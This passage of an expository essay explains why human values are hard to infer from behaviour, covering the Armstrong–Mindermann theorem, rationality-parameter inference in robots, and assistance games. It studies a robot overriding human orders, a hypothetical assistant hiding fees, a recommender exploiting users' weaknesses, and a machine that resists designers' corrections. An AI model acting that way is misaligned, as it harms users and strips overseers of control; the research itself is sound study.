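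Substituting β for −β turns the last integral into ∫ P(D | R, β) p(−β) dβ. Because p(−β) = p(β), this equals P(D | R). R and −R therefore have the same marginal likelihood for every possible record, and no number of choices can change the odds between them. For example, if β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the likelihood of eight teas and two coffees is about 0.0030 whether tea or coffee is worth 1 more.

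An observer who thinks a negative β is possible but unlikely can learn from behaviour, but only up to a limit. Suppose β is 1 with probability 95% and −1 with probability 5%. After the ten mornings, the odds that tea is the better drink are about 18 to 1. A thousand more mornings at the same rate would raise them to their limit of 19 to 1, which is the observer's initial odds that β is positive. Assuming that β is always positive removes this limit, but that is a substantive assumption about people that their choices cannot test.

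For sequences of choices, reversing both signs is not quite enough, because Q is calculated on the assumption that the person will act as well as possible later. The mirror image of a good planner must also be based on the assumption that the person will act as badly as possible later. Such a planner is easy to define, so the ambiguity remains.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with one in physics. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but this hardly matters because either theory will do for making predictions. With preferences it does matter, because the two explanations imply opposite choices for a host who wants to serve the better drink.

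### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from a single number to a person's whole way of deciding. Their planner p is any rule that turns a reward function R into a policy π = p(R), so it includes the person's skills, false beliefs and biases. The observer has to infer both p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π completely, that is, what the person would do in every situation.

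Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore rules out no reward function.

A cautious helper cannot avoid the risk either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the helper's regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose a host chooses between serving tea and coffee, with rewards between −1 and 1. The largest regret is 2, from serving a drink worth −1 instead of one worth 1. A host who serves tea with probability q has an expected regret of 2(1 − q) if tea is the good drink and 2q if coffee is. At least one of these is always 1 or more.

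An observer who knows the planner can infer the reward with much less ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate's results for Boltzmann-rational people show. Observing the person in several environments can help further. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward also works in new ones. Extra environments do not help in this way when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the person's behaviour in all of them.

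A good fit does not confirm the assumed planner either. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability can be described as maximum-entropy behaviour for some reward function, which need not be the person's own. In a one-off choice with β = 1, setting each option's reward to the logarithm of its probability produces such a function. The noisy-rational model fitted the procrastinating Alice badly only because the observer considered so few reward functions. An observer who could give her a separate reward for each day could have concluded that she dislikes working on the first eight days and enjoys it on the ninth.

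### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this preference does not exclude a planner that ignores its input, even though such a planner looks like a trick. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which here is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function.

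All five explanations in the table predict the behaviour of the person in the earlier example, who sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way.

| Planner | Reward function | Advice to a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation when it is close | Café meal 4, doughnut 2, no lunch 0 | Suggest a route that avoids the doughnut shop |
| Perfect | 1 for each step the person took, 0 for any other | Leave the person alone |
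| Indifferent: takes these steps whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing the helper does matters |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst action | −1 for each step the person took, 0 for any other | Make the person do anything else |
| The first planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | Café meal −4, doughnut −2, no lunch 0 | Keep the person from eating |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle degenerate. The proof that they are simple has three steps:

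1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. Applying one to the other gives π, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra instruction to become a program for π.
2. Another short instruction turns a program for π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, it is "ignore the reward and run π". For the perfect planner, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
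3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the person is.

The last explanation in the table differs from the first by only two minus signs. Choosing the explanation with fewer minus signs would not reliably pick the right one. For example, someone who avoids burning themselves could be maximising a reward equal to minus the number of burns or minimising a reward equal to the number of burns, and the second description is shorter.

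The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, but it does not show that the true pair is more complicated than they are. A simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the true pair were the shortest way to generate the policy π, and a degenerate pair took 30 bits more, the true pair would be about a billion times as probable.

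Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the missing step. They argue that a reasonable pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour despite centuries of trying. This makes it plausible that a reasonable pair is very complicated. But the conjecture compares the pair's complexity with that of the human's whole policy, and the shortest program for that policy would also be very long. The problem of the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, because the reversed pair's complexity is within a few bits of the true pair's whether or not the conjecture holds.

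Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Taking running time into account does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as π. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent planner, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the perfect planner.

An observer can still predict behaviour, since prediction requires only π. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, also denies that the theorem means nobody can ever know what anyone wants. The theorem shows that the observer needs at least one assumption that does not come from observation, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It does not show how many such assumptions are needed or how hard they are to write down.

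The theorem also covers comparisons, a form of interactive feedback in which a person says which of two things is better. Each answer is a choice, and a planner that ignores the reward can explain the answers just as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* nevertheless cites the theorem as a difficulty with learning from demonstrations, in contrast to interactive feedback.

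### Excluding the absurd explanations

Some readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* think the absurd explanations are easy to exclude. One commenter gives the example of picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when self-harm was also possible. This seems to refute any reward function that reverses ordinary aims, but only because we already know which outcome is better for the person. Armstrong replies that each example excludes some wrong explanations but leaves many others that are simpler than the true one, and that supplying enough examples would amount to writing the reward function by hand.

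A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a more general rule. It argues that successful planners are more likely to exist, so a planner should get a higher probability the more reward it earns on average across randomly chosen reward functions. This makes the indifferent and anti-rational planners less probable. But no planner earns more than the perfect one, so the rule would also make the observer more inclined to treat every bias as something the person wants.

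Some rival explanations of the same behaviour are plausible. Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, describes a person bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. If the announcer mentions a high number first, the person bids more. Psychologists call this anchoring and regard it as a bias, but the person might enjoy naming numbers close to ones they have just heard. The person also bids more for milk chocolate than for dark. They may like it better, or they may prefer dark chocolate and be swayed because the announcer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour". Hearing the word "sweet" might also make the chocolate more enjoyable. Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that lead to the same bids.

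An experimenter could try to distinguish a bias towards an announced number from a taste for matching it by letting the person choose the number. Someone who enjoys matching numbers would ask for a low one, so that they could match it with a low bid. Someone who wanted to avoid the bias might ask for the amount they already meant to bid. But an extra term in the reward function, such as a liking for announcements that match one's own valuation, can explain the second response too. Armstrong argues that this term seems contrived to us because we already assume a good deal about people, for example that they want money and are fairly sensible about getting it.

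### How people read one another

People manage to interpret each other every day. *Normative assumptions* points out that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias rather than a value. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree about what counts as a bias must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments from 1974 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer could learn to predict all these judgements, but the judgements are also behaviour, and they help separate values from irrationality only if the observer assumes they are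 roughly correct. Armstrong (2019) goes further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that a statement about someone's preferences is an interpretation we choose to adopt and not a fact about the world. The theorem does not require this view, because there could be a fact about what someone prefers even if their behaviour does not determine it.

It is an open question how much an observer would have to be told to separate values from irrationality. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, an algorithm can learn to distinguish biases from preferences from a few labelled examples, then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too tangled for it to generalise from a few examples. For instance, he considers anchoring closer in form to a taste than to hindsight bias. Horter and colleagues' experiments suggest a case between these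 two, since their language model recognised some types of bias far better than others, though only in questions with correct answers.

### Words, approval and regret

The theorem also covers what people say they want, because speech is a kind of behaviour. A dishonest politician's promises, for example, reveal little about the politician's aims. Words become evidence about values once the observer assumes something about what they mean. *Normative assumptions* considers the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, and *Normative assumptions answers emotions and narratives* extends it to what people say in general. If the person who ate the doughnut says they regret it, the assumption about regret rules out the explanation that they planned perfectly and got what they wanted.

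A comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The same preferences lie behind both, so any difference between the two must come from bias. Suppose someone buys the doughnut 70% of the time but, when asked the next day, says 90% of the time that the café would have been better. Let Δ be the amount by which the café meal is worth more, and give actions and approval separate rationality parameters, β₁ and β₂. Then

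β₁Δ = ln(0.3 / 0.7) ≈ −0.85 and β₂Δ = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

One of the two parameters must be negative, so either the actions or the answers are systematically wrong. The purchases alone could not have shown that anything was wrong. But the equations hold equally well whether the person wants the café meal and gives in to temptation or wants the doughnut and says what sounds healthy, so the observer still has to decide whether to trust the purchases or the answers.

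Knowing how a person reaches a decision may help separate their values from their irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls. She may want the money and, judging by her cards, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and his confidence may have convinced her that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, its code could show whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning actually represents that chance, and a brain has no labelled variables.

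An observer can understand a program completely and still be unable to separate the agent's values from its irrationality. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The same code is consistent with the switch overriding what the agent wants, freeing it from a constraint or changing what it enjoys.

Researchers can try to change how people express their preferences instead of inferring it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to express their preferences as the observer's model assumes. To confirm that this worked, an observer still needs some independent knowledge of what the people wanted.

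### Learning the planner from many tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn the planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always minimises the reversed reward plans the same way everywhere too. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

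The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Training can adjust the network, the reward function or both until the output matches the observed behaviour. When the rewards on 7,000 maps were known, the observer trained the network on those maps, then kept it fixed and inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, the observer trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on all 8,000 maps.

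The maps were 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. The simulated people were perfect planners, naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each of these six types came with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward earned by planning well for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

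| Observer | Six types without noise | Six types with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect planner | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns both, starting from a perfect planner | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learns both, with no such start | 3% | 3% | 3% |

On average, both learning methods beat the two fixed assumptions, but much of their advantage came from adapting to noise. When people were biased but not noisy, learning the planner did no better than assuming they were perfect. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and used that to pick the better fixed assumption, would have matched the method that learned without known rewards. Learning with known rewards did help with noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring nearly 99%, compared with about 76% under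 the Boltzmann assumption.

The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. The observer without initial training on perfect planners inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted people's moves on new maps better than any other observer for all twelve types of person. When the person was a perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the observer that started from a perfect planner. Its inferred rewards scored the same 2.6% for every type, which suggests that the network had accounted for nearly all the behaviour and left the reward function with little to explain, much like the indifferent planner.

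Learning the planner also introduced error, because the network planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed a perfect planner, the score for people who really were perfect planners rose to 98%, from 87% with the planner learned from known rewards. The exact calculation averaged 96% across all six types without noise, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them, but only 48% for the noisy types. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until learned planners improve, observers will need to combine flexible learning with what is already known about human biases. Abels and colleagues' later work on language models is one example.

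These methods get around the theorem by making assumptions, some less visible than others. Starting from a perfect planner discourages the anti-rational explanation, but not the explanation that the person plans perfectly and wanted everything they did. The experiments limited that second explanation by letting rewards depend only on the square a person was in, not on the move they made. The method with known rewards needs tasks in which the observer already knows what the person wants. Researchers can look this up in a simulation, but with real people they would have to assign the goal, and people may err differently when the goal is their own. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration study has the same drawback.

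## Acting on inferred values when the model of the person may be wrong

A host who has to serve breakfast tomorrow cannot wait for proof that their model of the guest is correct. They have to act on their current posterior, even though some of its assumptions are probably false.

### Choosing an action when β is uncertain

The usual rule is to pick the action a with the highest expected reward, averaged over every combination of reward function and β:

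E[R(a) | D] = Σ_R Σ_β R(a) × P(R, β | D)

R(a) does not depend on β, so the host can sum over β first and then average R(a) over the marginal posterior of R. As a shortcut, the host might be tempted to find the most probable combination of R and β and act as if it were true.

The two rules can recommend different actions. Suppose a guest at a buffet takes nut cake instead of plain cake, and the host later has to decide which to serve them. There is a 90% chance that the guest values nut cake at 1 more than plain cake, and a 10% chance that they have an allergy that makes it worse by 100. There is also an 80% chance that the guest reads the labels and has a β of 1, and a 20% chance that they pick at random and have a β of 0.

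| Guest | Prior | Probability of taking nut cake | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes nuts, β = 1 | 72% | 73% | 84.0% |
| Likes nuts, β = 0 | 18% | 50% | 14.4% |
| Allergic, β = 1 | 8% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Allergic, β = 0 | 2% | 50% | 1.6% |

A host who acts on the most probable row serves nut cake and expects to gain 1. Averaging over all four rows gives 0.984 × 1 − 0.016 × 100 ≈ −0.6, so plain cake is better. The danger comes entirely from the possibility that the guest wasn't paying attention. A host who used the average β of 0.84 would miss this and still serve nut cake, because an allergic guest with that β would practically never take it.

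If the host can ask about allergies for a penalty of 0.1 and trust the answer, the expected value rises to about 0.88, higher than for serving either cake without asking. A host who acts only on the best guess sees no reason to ask.

### A falling β as a warning

A machine may also need β itself, to predict what a person will do next. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone that crosses a room where someone is walking. In the drone's model, the person heads for a known place by the shortest route, with Boltzmann-rational deviations. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that isn't in the model will look irrational. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as a measure of how well the model explains the person's movements, and call it "model confidence".

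After each step, the drone updates its probability for every value of β by Bayes' rule:

new P(β) ∝ P(observed step | β) × old P(β)

Suppose the person can step towards the goal, left, right or backwards, which lengthens the walk by 0, 1, 1 or 2 metres respectively. With β = 10, the person almost always steps towards the goal, and steps left about once in 22,000 times. With β = 0.05, the person steps towards the goal 26% of the time and left 25% of the time. If the drone considers only these two values of β and starts with even odds, five steps towards the goal bring the odds to about 800 to 1 in favour of β = 10. A single step left then shifts the odds towards β = 0.05 by a factor of about 5,500, leaving them at 7 to 1 in favour of β = 0.05.

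The system uses about ten values of β and evens out their probabilities slightly between updates, so the person's older steps have less influence. It averages its predictions over β and rejects any planned position with more than a 1% chance of a collision. When its estimate of β falls, the predicted positions spread out and the drone gives the person more room.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking a total of 48 paths, then flew simulated drones among the recordings. They compared a drone that inferred β with drones that used fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three drones did about equally well. When people had to avoid a spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone that inferred β usually kept further away from them and arrived sooner. When people walked to an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but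 arrived several seconds sooner. Because these were recordings, the walkers could not react to the drone.

### Learning from a push

A robot that learns what people want can also draw false conclusions that continue to affect its behaviour. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's model has no feature for distance from people, but the push also happens to lower the arm. If the robot assumes that its model can explain every push, it infers that the person wants the arm closer to the table and keeps it there.

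In principle, the robot can address this by inferring the feature weights together with β. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour, that set and a high β become more probable together. If no set does, the estimate of β falls for all of them, and the closer it gets to 0, the less the robot learns from the push. As in earlier examples, the weights need a fixed overall size.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Its model included distance from a laptop, and when people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. The model did not include distance from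 the person's body, and when people kept the cup away from themselves, the robot spread its probability over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They ask how much effort the person wasted. Let E be the squared force of the push minus the squared force of the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features equally. The log-likelihood of β is then approximately (k/2) × ln β − βE plus a constant, where k is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting its derivative to zero gives

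β = k / (2E)

For a seven-joint arm, a push with a squared force of 10 gives β = 3.5 if the gentlest equivalent push has a squared force of 9, and β = 0.5 if that squared force is 3. Someone who wants the arm lower pushes straight down, while someone who wants it further from their body pushes mostly sideways, which is an inefficient way to lower it.

The robot uses earlier pushes, whose purpose the researchers had specified, to convert β into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights. In a study with 12 participants, Bobu and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned fully from every push. Each participant corrected the height or tilt of a cup, and the robot's model included the relevant feature in two of the four tasks. Estimating β significantly reduced regret in the two tasks where the feature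 was missing (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference in the others. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but did not feel that the robot understood them better. The researchers had shown them which path to teach, so the study did not involve their own preferences.

### Careless people and missing features

A low β indicates that the model explains the behaviour badly, but not why. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose.

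For example, suppose a café serves tea and coffee in blue and white mugs at random, and a customer always takes the blue mug. An observer who records only the drinks sees the customer choose tea about half the time. If the observer assumes that the drinks differ in value by 1, in one direction or the other, the inferred β is close to 0, as it would be for someone who picks a mug without looking. Treating the choices as noise misses the customer's strong preference for blue mugs. The observer who left out discounting made a similar mistake by explaining Alice's procrastination as random choice.

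Repeating a question can help an observer tell random choices from a preference the model leaves out, even if the observer doesn't know which feature is missing. If a café twice offers tea in a blue mug and coffee in a white one, someone who picks at random has a 50% chance of making the same choice both times, while a customer who likes blue mugs always does. Consistency doesn't prove a preference, though, because a shopper who never notices the cheaper peanuts will also keep buying the more expensive ones.

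A missing feature can also go undetected. When Bobu and colleagues had people start in a different position, some who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. The robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. Adding more features to the model makes this more likely, since some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration. Varied demonstrations help, because the wrong explanation is less likely to fit them all.

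*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) multiplies the weight w_i of each feature i by a separate β_i, so demonstrations reveal only the product β_i × w_i. If the product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature, or may have been too busy with other things to attend to it. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and compares this variation with simulations in which an agent either pursues or ignores the feature. It then uses a language model to estimate which of the features are likely to matter, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations.

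In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with questions comparing pairs of robot movements. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. In simulations, the movements it ranked highest earned 13.0% more reward after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten, than those ranked highest by a standard method that trusted the demonstrations for every feature.

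In a study with 12 people, both this starting point and telling people which feature to attend to improved the results (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers told the robot which features had been poorly taught, so the study did not test whether it could find them. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, directing attention to it improved the results at first, but they then got worse because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. Since both methods start from a list of possible features, neither can discover a feature that is not on it.

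### When a robot should override an order

People who give orders make mistakes, so a robot that knows their values might do better by sometimes disobeying. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The robot infers the person's values from the orders and then decides whether to comply. They prove that if the robot's model is correct, maximising expected reward does at least as well on average as always obeying. The two policies are identical only if the person never errs. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding them, but the longer it takes to learn what they value.

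The assumed rationality β̂ affects when the robot overrides an order. Suppose it starts with odds of 4 to 1 that tea is worth 1 more than coffee rather than 1 less, and the person orders coffee. The order multiplies the odds by exp(−β̂). With β̂ = 1, the odds still favour tea by 1.5 to 1, so the robot brings tea. With β̂ = 2, they favour coffee by 1.8 to 1, so it obeys. The robot switches from overriding to obeying at β̂ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A robot that underestimates β therefore overrides orders it should have followed, so the earlier advice to err on the low side calls for caution.

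A robot that ignores its prior and uses the maximum-likelihood estimate would bring coffee for any positive β̂. Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β̂ never changes what such a robot does, because the error only rescales the estimated values. They also show that the robot obeys the first order whenever some values in its model would make that order the best one, provided the model allows large enough values. But it also obeys a first order given by mistake, even when it had good reason to expect a different one.

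Leaving relevant features out of the robot's model does more harm than including irrelevant ones. Suppose a robot can add zero, one or two spoons of sugar to a cup of tea, and assumes that the tea's value rises or falls in proportion to the amount of sugar. Under that model, the best amount is always zero or two, unless the person doesn't care. If the person orders one spoon, the robot will override them every time. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but gained as much in the long run. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

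They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether it would have complied if it had received only that order. If it would have refused too many, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations with missing features, this worked better than trusting the model, and it did no harm when the model was complete.

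By contrast, the robot arm mostly ignores a push it can't explain when it updates its weights. The two policies are compatible because a robot can follow an order, such as adding one spoon of sugar, without inferring why the person gave it or what they will want next time.

### Assistants that assume the wrong kind of person

An assistance game is a model in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about the reward from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the machine infers from an action depends on the whole policy it attributes to the person, because an action is evidence of a goal only if the person would have acted differently with another goal.

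A wrong assumption about how people behave can be dangerous. Suppose an assistant books hotels and can hide an extra fee in the small print. It assumes that customers read everything, so that 95% of those who mind the fee would cancel and 95% of those who don't mind would accept. This customer never reads the small print and accepts. If the assistant starts at even odds, one acceptance moves the odds to 19 to 1 that the customer doesn't mind hidden fees, and a second moves them to 361 to 1. Averaging over positive values of the rationality parameter β would not reverse this conclusion, because accepting is always more probable for someone who doesn't mind. But if the assistant assigned a 50% probability to the customer never reading the small print, the odds would stay below 2 to 1 however many bookings the customer accepted.

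An assistant can also go wrong by withholding help. If someone gives up on a puzzle they can't solve without a hint, an assistant that assumes they could have solved it will infer that they didn't want to. If giving hints has any downside, the assistant will then withhold the hint and never find out that it was wrong.

The assistant also influences which choices people face. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If the assistant offers only tea and coffee, the person's answers fit a consistent ranking, and the assistant may never ask about the other two pairs, which would show that the preferences are circular.

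One response is to make the assistant uncertain about people's rationality as well as their values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes each person by their tastes and their degree of rationality. This protects against a wrong noise level, but not against kinds of error that the model leaves out, such as never reading the small print. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more general objection that assistance games allow the machine to be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, there may be no such function. A low β might indicate that none of the machine's candidate functions fits, but it would not determine what the machine should do instead.

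### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

Modelling biases more accurately would prevent many of these mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that it also gives a machine the means to exploit people. They simulated a system that recommends one of 1,000 new videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features related to what users value, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that a user finishes a video is

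exp(−d_v² − d_w²)

where d_v is the distance between the video and the user's values, and d_w is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100 × d_v² to the user, compared with doing something else.

For example, a video with d_v² = 0.05 and d_w² = 0.7 is worth 5 to the user, who finishes it 47% of the time. A video with d_v² = 0.13 and d_w² = 0.13 is worth −3, but the user finishes it 77% of the time. A system that maximizes the completion rate will recommend the second.

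On average across 150 simulated users, a system given both the users' values and their weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 per recommendation. A system that always recommended the video closest to each user's values got users to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3. Among the systems designed to maximise viewing, the one initially given only values did the least harm, and the one initially given only weaknesses did more harm than the one given neither. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that machines should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour.

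In their own results, however, withholding knowledge of people's weaknesses only delayed the harm. The system that knew nothing at the start also harmed users, having learned to exploit their weaknesses just by observing which videos they finished. Over time, all the systems that maximised viewing converged on the same behaviour. The recommendations that benefited users came from a system with a different goal. The model also assumes that matching a user's weaknesses has no value to them, so it could hardly have shown that knowing people's weaknesses is as harmless as knowing their values.

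Gorman and Armstrong's argument is stronger for a machine still in development, whose designers are still correcting its goals. If such a machine learns to manipulate people before it learns what they value, it may be able to resist the corrections. But learning values first is difficult because it requires normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to supply some of these by hand.

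Some facts about people's errors are easier to exploit than others. If a system knows that a user has a β of 1, it can predict that they will pick the worse of two videos 27% of the time when the videos differ in value to them by 1, but it can't tell from this how to make them do it more often. If it learns that the user's β drops late at night, it can show its worst videos then, when the user is more likely to pick them.
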